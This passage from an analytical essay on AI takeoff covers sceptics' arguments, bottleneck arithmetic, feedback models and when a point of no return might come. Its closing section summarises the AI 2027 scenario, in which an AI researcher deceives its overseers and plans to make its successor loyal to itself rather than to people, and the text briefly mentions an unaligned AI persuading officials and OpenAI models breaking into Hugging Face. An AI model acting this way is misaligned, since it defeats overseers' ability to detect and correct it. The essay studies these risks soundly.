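Other critics expect AI to help solve the problem. If everyone had an AI that reliably served their interests, they could ask it whether a policy would eventually leave them powerless, and reject the policy if so. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they propose developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But good advice is not enough if a company or country that followed it would give up an advantage its rivals kept. The critics' case is stronger for choices a single government can make than for those that need an international agreement.

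### Whose influence

Kokotajlo's definition concerns "we AI risk reducers", a small group. They could lose their influence because officials stopped listening, even though those officials could still shut down every AI company in the country. The group's influence may be the right thing to measure for someone choosing a career in AI safety, but it is a poor basis for saying that humanity has passed a point of no return, because a new government might start listening again.

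Governments can also keep their influence while their citizens lose it. A state with automated police and soldiers might control AI development completely and use AI to make itself impossible to remove. It would have more power than ever to decide the outcome, while most people would have almost none. Whether that counts as a loss of human influence depends on whether a few rulers can represent everyone, and on who decides which outcomes are good.

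Ord takes the broadest view and treats humanity as a single agent with its own interests. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he said that managing dangerous technology wouldn't be very hard if it were a "single player game", because humanity could simply develop its powers more carefully. In practice, if one country holds back, others may go ahead and create a similar amount of risk.

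Humanity's influence therefore depends on how well countries can cooperate. Suppose governments acting separately have 15 points of influence, but would have 40 if they could rely on one another to keep an agreement. They have the extra 25 points only if they have time to negotiate the agreement and some way to check that everyone is keeping it. If AI advanced too quickly for that, they would lose those 25 points even though each government could still switch off every data centre on its own territory.

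## The view that there is no line to cross

Even the writers who doubt that human influence will end on a particular date expect AI to bring a transition unlike earlier ones. Another group, made up of economists, engineers and social scientists, disagrees. They expect AI to do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and of the work in the rest of the economy, but unevenly and over decades, much as electric motors gradually replaced steam. A historian might later divide that spread into early, middle and late periods, but the people living through it would not pass a point of no return.

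In the strongest version of this view, AI may soon match the best people at most intellectual tasks, but each improvement in AI would still take more work than the last, so even tireless AI researchers would struggle to speed progress up for long. Proponents also argue that people and organisations outside the AI companies change slowly, and that the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest.

### Diminishing returns inside AI companies

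In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His premise is that returns diminish at every step between more resources and better AI, and that they would keep diminishing even if AIs did all the research.

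A feedback loop below the threshold still adds to progress. In the simplest model, if the loop has a fifth of the required strength, an improvement of size 1 leads to a further improvement of 0.2, which leads to one of 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. AI would add a quarter to the progress that comes from people and new chips, but progress would still depend on a growing supply of both.

Naam's most striking evidence, which he repeats in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), comes from OpenAI. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7 percent more for each doubling of tokens. A count of experiments doesn't show whether researchers chose better ones. A shortage of chips may also have kept the number down, though an AI workforce would face the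 same shortage.

The later essay adds that running more AIs in parallel mainly solves problems sooner, and that adding agents soon stops helping them solve harder problems. Naam says he has less experimental data on this than he would like. The limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because the gain in speed can be very large. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. A single agent doing the same amount of work would have needed about a century.

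Other calibrations give the loop a better chance of producing an explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation GovAI, models two kinds of progress. Gains in capability let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and gains in efficiency let the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already do. If chips and human labour are fixed, an explosion needs both. An AI that could do every task but used too much compute would run out of chips, and an efficient AI that could do only half the tasks would have to wait for people to do the rest. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is on a "knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, and doubt about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty. Recent data can therefore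 support several estimates, including Naam's, which he himself calls tentative.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave an engineer's version of the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026. He writes that an intelligence explosion needs a loop in which models keep producing better models, each gain is bigger than the last, and nothing is lost along the way. He expects friction to break all these conditions, and he expects that in retrospect progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

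Lambert's central premise is that AI research can't be reduced to targets that an AI can optimise one at a time. Agents can already run experiments to lower a model's test loss, which measures its errors on data it hasn't seen, but a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. Developers have to improve many abilities at once without making others worse. In post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training run, Lambert thinks over 90 percent of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He says that when he was a doctoral student, people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, but it never changed his job.

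He also doubts that companies can make good use of very large numbers of agents. A researcher can direct three or four, and some people get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AIs to run into the same limit soon, partly because copies of similar models tend to produce similar solutions. He adds that people will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he considers this a minor source of friction.

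Naam's argument allows for a late stage, but without an intelligence explosion. Lambert doubts that AI will replace top researchers soon, because their work depends on intuition and managing complexity. His argument, by contrast, removes the line between the middle and late stages, but only while AI lacks those skills.

### Slow change outside AI companies

The best-known argument about the wider world comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still transform society. They reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

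The main premise of *AI as Normal Technology* is that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides this process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion starts with early adopters, such as individuals who use AI to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to the technology. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

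Different AI applications go through the stages of invention, innovation and diffusion at different times, so no single date would divide the whole process into a middle and a late stage. An accountancy firm might be reorganising itself around one AI product while a hospital is still waiting for permission to try another.

The argument does not depend on models being disappointing, because firms, hospitals and courts would still have to adopt a much better one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was a disappointment that they might have misunderstood that view.

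The two have since been explicit that their framework is conditional. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on subjects including recursive self-improvement. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit social transformation more than AI progress does.

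The framework describes what will happen if there is no discontinuity, so it can't be evidence that there won't be one. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions whether "normal" is the right word. It reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path, over the next few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. That would be a slow takeoff in the everyday sense of "slow", but still a takeoff if AI then went far beyond human ability.

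The economist Charles Jones gives a reason for the delay in a 2026 paper that Cunningham quotes. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and the ones that nobody has automated, which Jones calls "weak links", hold back output. If AI read every scan at a hospital in seconds, patients would still wait for nurses, beds and surgeons. The hospital might treat a few more people, but further improvements in reading scans would be worth very little. Jones expects automated intelligence to accelerate growth, but says this requires automating the vast majority of the weak links. His argument therefore allows for a line, but a late one, and growth might look fairly ordinary for most of the time before it.

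Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, not from automating research and development. An AI that does an accountant's or a driver's job adds to output directly, whereas a discovery adds to output only after people have developed it, built it and put it to use. Cunningham's collection includes a similar conclusion by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who wrote in 2023 that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone.

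If Erdil and Barnett are right, the crossover in AI research is less important than its prominence suggests. A company could automate its whole research staff while people still did most of the jobs that matter to economic output. But their argument is about where economic value comes from, and a system that is worth little to the economy could still be very good at building its successor.

### Stages defined by economic growth

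Anyone who thinks the economy matters most could mark the stages by its growth rate. Nordhaus placed his economic singularity at growth of 20 percent a year. In 2021 Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as more than 30 percent a year, and Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used the same number in 2024, describing it as about ten times the typical rate of today's leading economies.

| Growth in world output | Time for output to double | What it would mark |
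|---|---|---|
| About 3% a year | 23 years | Recent growth |
| 20% a year | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's singularity |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |

On this scale, the middle stage might begin when growth rises clearly above its usual range, and the late stage when growth reaches 20 or 30 percent. The world in December 2026 would still be in the early stage, whatever has happened inside AI companies.

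The choice between a 20 and a 30 percent threshold matters only if the growth rate changes slowly. If the rate doubled every decade from 3 percent, it would pass 20 percent after about 27 years and 30 percent after about 33. If it doubled every year, it would pass the two thresholds about seven months apart.

A growth threshold also needs a rule about recoveries. Suppose a war cut world output from 100 to 50, and output then recovered to 70 in a year. That 40 percent growth would pass Davidson's threshold, although the world would be poorer than before the war. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this by requiring output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year.

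Economists use "singularity" to describe very different rates of growth. In 2008 Robin Hanson described one in which the world economy would double in a week to a month. Even at the slower rate, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, whereas Nordhaus's threshold is growth of only 20% a year.

According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, Davidson has also measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. His median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. This estimate covers only what AI could do, and an economy full of weak links might take much longer to use those abilities.

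### Fast laboratories and slow economies

AI companies can adopt a new tool within days, without waiting for the rest of the economy, because they write the software, own the computers and employ the people who use both. Diffusion might take decades in medicine but weeks in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about slow adoption in hospitals even if AI companies had already entered the late stage.

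There is some evidence that the laboratories are speeding up. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) describes METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Smith points out that the assessment relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data the public can't see.

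*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. If the rate had exactly doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That weakens Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. In the simple picture above, a loop that adds 80 percent has about 44 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is closer to that threshold than Naam's estimate.

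Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more in research spending than the last. Naam cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the pace of progress. AI could be making researchers far more productive while much of the gain goes into keeping up with harder problems.

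Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon overtake people in AI research, as it has in mathematics. In the essay that Smith quotes, he argues that AI has overtaken people within a few years wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that it can do both in AI research. Lambert's objection applies here, since the results that are easy to check, such as a lower test loss, are not always the ones that matter. Testing an idea for training a large model may also occupy expensive chips for weeks, whereas a proof needs no experiments. But a good part of AI research consists of making code faster and training cheaper, and an AI can check its work on both.

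Some effects of AI also don't depend on anyone adopting it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though Hugging Face had not decided to use them. In Kokotajlo's examples, an unaligned AI wins by persuading a few officials, long before it changes most workplaces. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect output to grow slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect people to have decades to respond to danger.

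A simulation by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, helps show where slow institutions would protect people. Its agents search for discoveries by choosing hypotheses to test. More intelligent agents choose better, but their tests take just as long. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where tests were 100 times slower. In the digital setting, adding ten steps that required authorisation cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The simulation assumes that agents can't speed up their tests, but a more intelligent agent might invent faster ones. The benefit of authorisation also disappears if the agent can break in without it.

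### Which arguments survive the results of 2026

Sceptics have a poor record of forecasting what AI can do. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Those who took GPT-5's disappointing reception that summer as a sign of slowing progress were also wrong, if METR is right about the months that followed.

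The mathematical results of 2026 are a more serious problem for arguments about AI's limits. After the Navier–Stokes solution in September, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The claim that AI can only recombine known results or do routine work is no longer plausible. Lambert wrote in March that it would be "nearly impossible" to channel 10,000 AI workers into one problem, and OpenAI did so within six months. His claim might still hold for the much narrower set of problems where a computer can't check the answer.

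Patel's change of emphasis is informative because he had long criticized confident forecasts. For a year and a half he argued that AI's lack of basic learning abilities made it less productive at work. He still holds that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI research is unusually well suited to AI's existing strengths.

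These results barely weaken the argument about weak links. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't get a factory built, and mathematicians can check it without reorganising an institution such as a hospital. The argument from diffusion still stands as a claim about the economy. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* disputes the original essay's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion, but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035.

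The point about diminishing returns also still stands, but it doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself. Naam estimates that the loop has only a fifth or a tenth of the strength it would need, while Tadepalli gives even odds that it can sustain itself. AI's success on hard mathematics problems doesn't show which estimate is closer, because it measures how able AI is rather than how much each gain in ability speeds up the next.

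Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, observes that their best arguments are about the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. Smith wrote in an introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027.

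## Is the change sharp or gradual?

The pace of research can rise abruptly even if AI's abilities grow smoothly. While people and AI share the work, research may run only a few times faster. Soon after AI has taken over nearly all of it, research may run many times faster. The late stage of a takeoff could therefore be very different from the middle stage, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

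### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes people 100 weeks, and they have to do its tasks one after another. AI then takes over a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it 100 times as fast. People do the rest at their old pace. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/100)

The first term in the denominator is the time people need, and the second is the time AI needs. This is Amdahl's law, which is why the AI Futures Project expected that making coding 100 times as fast would make research only five times as fast.

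| Share of the work AI does | Length of the project | Speed-up | Part of the project spent on human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 weeks | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 50.5 weeks | 2 | 99% |
| 90% | 10.9 weeks | 9 | 92% |
| 99% | 2 weeks | 50 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 week | 100 | 0% |

The project's length falls steadily, by just under a week for each percentage point of the work that AI takes over. But a week is a tiny part of a 50-week project and half of a two-week one, so going from 99 to 100 percent automation doubles the pace, just as going from zero to 50 percent does. At 90 percent, human work still takes up most of the project's time, so a company's staff could seem as indispensable as ever shortly before the company stopped needing them.

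How sudden this would feel depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work. If AI took over ten percentage points a year, research would be about nine times as fast after nine years and 100 times as fast after ten. The last few tasks may take longer to automate. Tadepalli estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each time AI doubles the length of task it can complete, it automates about 60 percent of the research work that still required people. Starting from no automation, five such doublings would make research about 2.5, 6, 14, 28 and 50 times as fast, a steep rise in which no single doubling stands out.

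METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate five doublings take less than two years. The 60 percent figure is much less certain. Tadepalli's range for the underlying parameter implies a figure from about 30 to 73 percent, and at 30 percent the same five doublings would make the project only about six times as fast.

Thomas Kwa's forecast for METR has a similar shape. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of AI research in January 2026, which makes research between 1.33 and 2 times as fast if the automated part takes almost no time. In his model, that share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Research output still grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations, partly because the supply of chips and researchers grows too.

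The late stage can therefore begin before AI can do every task. If humans do a fixed share of the work, the speed-up is limited, but the limit rises as that share shrinks. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion, on capability and on efficiency, can both be met without full automation. On his central estimates, each doubling of the total research done so far cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5, which is more than fast enough to meet the capability condition.

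### Where the arithmetic could fail

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design, argues that one of the law's standard assumptions, a fixed division of the work, no longer suits modern computers. That assumption may not suit research either, because AI creates new work for people, such as the code review that became a bottleneck at Anthropic. If checking AI's output added two weeks to the project at 99 percent automation, the speed-up would fall from 50-fold to 25-fold.

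People could also use AI to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes this possibility, known as Gustafson's law, as a counterpoint to Amdahl's law. A team whose AI runs experiments almost for free might try 100 versions of an idea instead of one. The team would benefit even if the project took as long as before, but the gain would come mostly from routine work, since people would still have to supply the new ideas.

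The formula also rules out substitution between tasks. In practice, a company could replace a week of a researcher's careful judgement with an hour of an AI's poorer judgement, and make up the difference by testing more ideas. Automation would then speed up research earlier, and the final increase would be less steep.

A delay that neither people nor AI can shorten would do the most to make the final speedup less sharp. Suppose five of the 100 weeks are spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed supply of chips, AI does 94 weeks' worth of the work, and people do the last week's worth. The project then takes 6.9 weeks, so research is 14 times as fast. Automating the last human week makes it only 17 times as fast, whereas without the wait it would have doubled the speed. Such a delay is a weak link in Jones's sense, and if AI research has many such links, the late stage will differ much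 less from the middle one.

### A reproduction number for AI progress

The bottleneck formula gives the pace of research for each level of automation, but it leaves out the feedback from faster research to better AI. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models that feedback and works out when it amplifies itself. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For AI, Burtsev defines

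R = χ*a*/σ

The recursive gain, *a*, is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research if none of the benefit were lost. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and all the other steps between a research result and the next AI system. χ can be high even when people do much of this work, as long as they do it efficiently. The frontier hardening, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes after the improvement.

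Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3 percent, but only half of that benefit survives, and further progress becomes 2 percent harder. R is then 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75, so the lead gained from the improvement shrinks with each development cycle. If all the benefit survived, R would be 1.5 and the lead would grow. Burtsev calls a system with R above 1 "supercritical". This threshold is close to the condition for accelerating growth in the earlier equation for AI software. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar threshold independently.

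His model measures AI capability, *x*, on a scale from 0, where AI is today, to 1, the limit of current methods. Capability grows at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *r*·(1 − *x*)²·e^Φ

Here *r* is the baseline pace of research. The middle term slows progress as AI nears the limit, so without feedback, progress would be only a quarter as fast at the halfway point. Φ is the accumulated help from AI, and depends on how capable AI was six months earlier, because an improvement takes time to reach the next system. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He sets *r* so that AGI takes 24 years without feedback, which roughly matches expert surveys. Closure starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves.

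His four scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. The crossing times are Burtsev's, and the values of R follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
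| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Crossing the critical value may not look like a takeoff. In the weak scenario, R rises above 1 after about three years and drops below it again about five years later, well before AGI. Throughout that time, the pace of progress stays within 10 percent of its starting value, so someone watching only the pace would see nothing unusual. It stays steady because AI's help roughly cancels the growing difficulty of the research. Without feedback, progress would have slowed to half its starting pace by the time AI reached the same level.

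Even when R is well above 1, the length of the development cycle limits how fast the feedback can act. The lead from an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If R is 1.06 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow by at most about 12 percent a year, however many chips and researchers a company adds.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed progress considerably. In the smooth scenario, R never exceeds 0.18, yet AGI arrives 2.7 years sooner than in the baseline and superintelligence 22 years sooner. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that R is above 1. Doubling the baseline research effort with no feedback would produce AGI in 12 years, slightly sooner than in the weakly supercritical scenario.

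Stronger feedback produces something like a sharp change. In the rapid scenario, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in about five months, compared with nearly 53 years in the smooth scenario. The same continuous equation yields both results, so we can't tell how abrupt a takeoff would be just from knowing that AI progress is continuous.

Burtsev's supercritical periods always end because he assumes that current methods have a limit and that progress gets harder as AI approaches it. A new method could raise the limit and increase R again, so a takeoff might come in several bursts separated by slower periods.

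R can also be above 1 for an industry even if it is below 1 for every company in it, provided the companies learn enough from one another. In one of Burtsev's examples, three such organisations share their advances freely and go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive companies take 6.1 years, although they put in more research effort. An inspector who examined one company at a time might therefore miss the self-amplifying loop.

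These results show what could happen but not how likely it is, because Burtsev chose the recursive gains to produce different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct measurements constrain them. His 24-year baseline is also far slower than some recent forecasts, such as METR's median date of 2032 for AI to do more than 99 percent of AI research. The calendar dates therefore matter less than the differences between scenarios. It is still unknown whether real feedback is weak or strong. In a July 2026 research note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

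### Davidson's model and its successors

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was an early attempt to estimate the length of a continuous takeoff. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year.

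To estimate the length of the takeoff, Davidson asked how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) developers would need to get from 20 to 100 percent, and how fast it would grow. His best guess was that they would need 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. If effective compute roughly tripled each year, this would take eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully lengthened the estimate to 12 years. Letting AI speed up research as it automated more tasks shortened it to five, and allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs gave the median of three. The feedback from AI to research more than halved the estimated length of the takeoff, even though AI improved continuously throughout.

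He expected AI to go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year, because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and AGI would multiply research effort more than tenfold. The report is now mainly of historical interest. It put the median date for AGI at 2043, and it left out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use.

Later models concentrate on AI research instead of all cognitive work. Davidson, Eth and Houlden start from the point where AI can do that research and examine whether progress then speeds up. Tadepalli's model doesn't need that starting point, because it depends on how fast the human share of research is shrinking. The AI Futures Project replaced percentages of tasks with named milestones. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model,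 largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. If that is right, more of the acceleration comes after coding is fully automated.

None of these models settles how sharp the change would be. Kwa found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of its automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially or faster, and forecasters disagree about which is right.

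### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers this question for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers found the participants through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and recommendations.

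Field grouped the answers by theme, and Anthropic's AI, Claude, sorted some of them into categories for the charts. The sample isn't random, and nobody else repeated Field's grouping to check it. The interviews took place just before the faster progress that METR dates from October 2025. They are useful for the reasoning the researchers gave, but they can't show how common each view is among AI researchers.

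Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI would first help with code, then handle parts of a research project, and finally run whole research cycles by itself. They disagreed about what would follow. One researcher at an AI company expected a threshold, saying, "I do think there is a bootstrapping level." This researcher thought AI must first be able to judge its own answers, after which the shortage of human time would no longer hold back progress. Another company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement isn't happening today but will one day start working, saying that "to me, it seems much more gradual."

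Others doubted that the process would sustain itself. In sixteen interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. They often mentioned limited computing power, and some thought AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to keep improving without human oversight. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

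The interviewers may have made the idea of a self-sustaining point seem more natural than it is, because they defined an intelligence explosion for participants as a process that sustains itself "past a certain point". Anyone who accepted that definition had accepted that such a point could exist. The two company researchers may also disagree less than they seem to. AI could take over one task after another, over a long period, until human time no longer limited progress. The bootstrapping level would then exist, but nobody would see a jump when AI reached it.

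### Stages without an exact line

If the change is gradual, it may seem that there are no stages. If a company where AI does 10 percent of the research is not in the late stage, and an extra tenth of a percentage point never moves a company from the middle stage to the late one, then after 900 such steps the company is still not in the late stage, even though AI does all the research.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to prove that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. That conclusion is absurd, so the argument must go wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where. Some think there is an exact line that nobody can know. Others think the claim about small steps isn't completely true, though nobody can name the step at which it fails. On either view, the difference between the stages is still real.

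The exact threshold for the late stage matters only for borderline companies. Whether the stage begins when AI does 90, 95 or 99 percent of the research, a company where AI does 30 percent hasn't reached it, and a company that no longer benefits from having human researchers has.

Forecasters and regulators still need a number, and they can have good reasons for choosing a conventional one. Davidson called his 20 percent starting point "fairly arbitrary". But he thought 5 percent would be too low, because AI might reach it through a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and 50 percent would be too high, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. Several numbers between those limits would have worked, but keeping to one lets people compare forecasts and notice when they change.

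One forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. For example, a score on a particular coding test is easy to check, but an AI might reach it and still be unable to run a research project.

A conventional cut-off can work like the use-by date on milk, which is exact even though milk goes off gradually, and is set early enough to leave a margin. The right margin for AI depends on how fast the last part of the change would be. If AI keeps automating 60 percent of the remaining human work every 131 days, it will go from doing 90 percent of the research to 99 percent in about 11 months. In the bottleneck example, research speeds up from nine to 50 times the human pace over those months. A rule that took effect at 90 percent would therefore give regulators less than a year to act before research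 reached 50 times the human pace.

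## Does the point of no return come before, with or after the late stage?

A deadline of less than a year matters most if nothing can be undone afterwards. Missing it would be harmful but not final if people could still redirect AI research once AI had taken it over. If they couldn't, the start of the late stage would be the point of no return, and irreversibility could mark the boundary between the middle and late stages.

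### Before the late stage

Suppose AI does a third of the research at a leading American company, and spies from a rival country copy the company's best model. The directors later decide that the technology is becoming too dangerous to develop. Stopping would no longer achieve much, because the rival can run its copy and build on it, and nobody can make the rival delete it. So the company and the rival both carry on. People still do most of the research in both countries, but neither country can change where it is heading.

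Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They give no reason to think an earlier model would be harder to steal.

Competition could close off the same options without theft. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together. The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. By September, AI executives were urging governments and even their rivals to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone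 to slow the AI race* (2026).

The signers evidently believe that people can still build those tools, so they are describing a trap that can be escaped. The theft of model weights is harder to undo, since nobody could ever be sure that every copy was gone. But a model stolen in the middle stage can't improve itself without researchers and a large supply of chips, and governments can restrict both. Stopping would therefore still be possible after a theft, but only by agreement.

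That option may have its own deadline. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss opportunities that close early. An agreement between rivals to share power is a good example. Each has a reason to sign while neither knows who will come out ahead, but a rival with a clear lead has less to gain from signing. One of them could take such a lead while people still do most of the research.

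The point of no return can therefore come before the late stage, as in Kokotajlo's example of an AI that is good only at persuasion. That point comes first only if no later event, such as a frightening accident, could reopen the closed options.

### At the start of the late stage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario in which the point of no return coincides with the late stage. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) called Agent-4 by September. Agent-4 speeds up research about 50 times, so a year's progress takes roughly a week. In October, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while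 the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is about two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and its successors eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it is misaligned and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read.

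The decision comes about a month after the SAR and before superintelligence, at the very beginning of the late stage. This decision is the last chance because Agent-4 is designing its successor, Agent-5, and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. In October, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow Agent-4's work, but they can still catch it in a lie and replace it with a weaker system. After Agent-5 takes over from Agent-4, the company's leaders depend on Agent-5's advice, and no weaker system is good enough to expose it.

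This seems to support the view that the late stage is irreversible, but the slowdown ending counts against it. There, too, AI does most of the research and goes on to become superintelligent, but a few people remain in charge of it. The two endings differ in whether anyone can trust the AI that designs its successor.

The slowdown ending is also less hopeful than it sounds, because the AI Futures Project later summarised the prediction in *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. For most people, then, the point of no return may have come before the committee met, when a handful of executives and officials became the only ones with a say in what happened.

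Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. The scenario shows that a last chance at this point is coherent, but not that it is likely. For that chance to arise, the first SAR must be misaligned, its overseers must find out just in time, and a close competitor must make waiting risky. If the overseers found nothing, there would be no obvious moment of decision.

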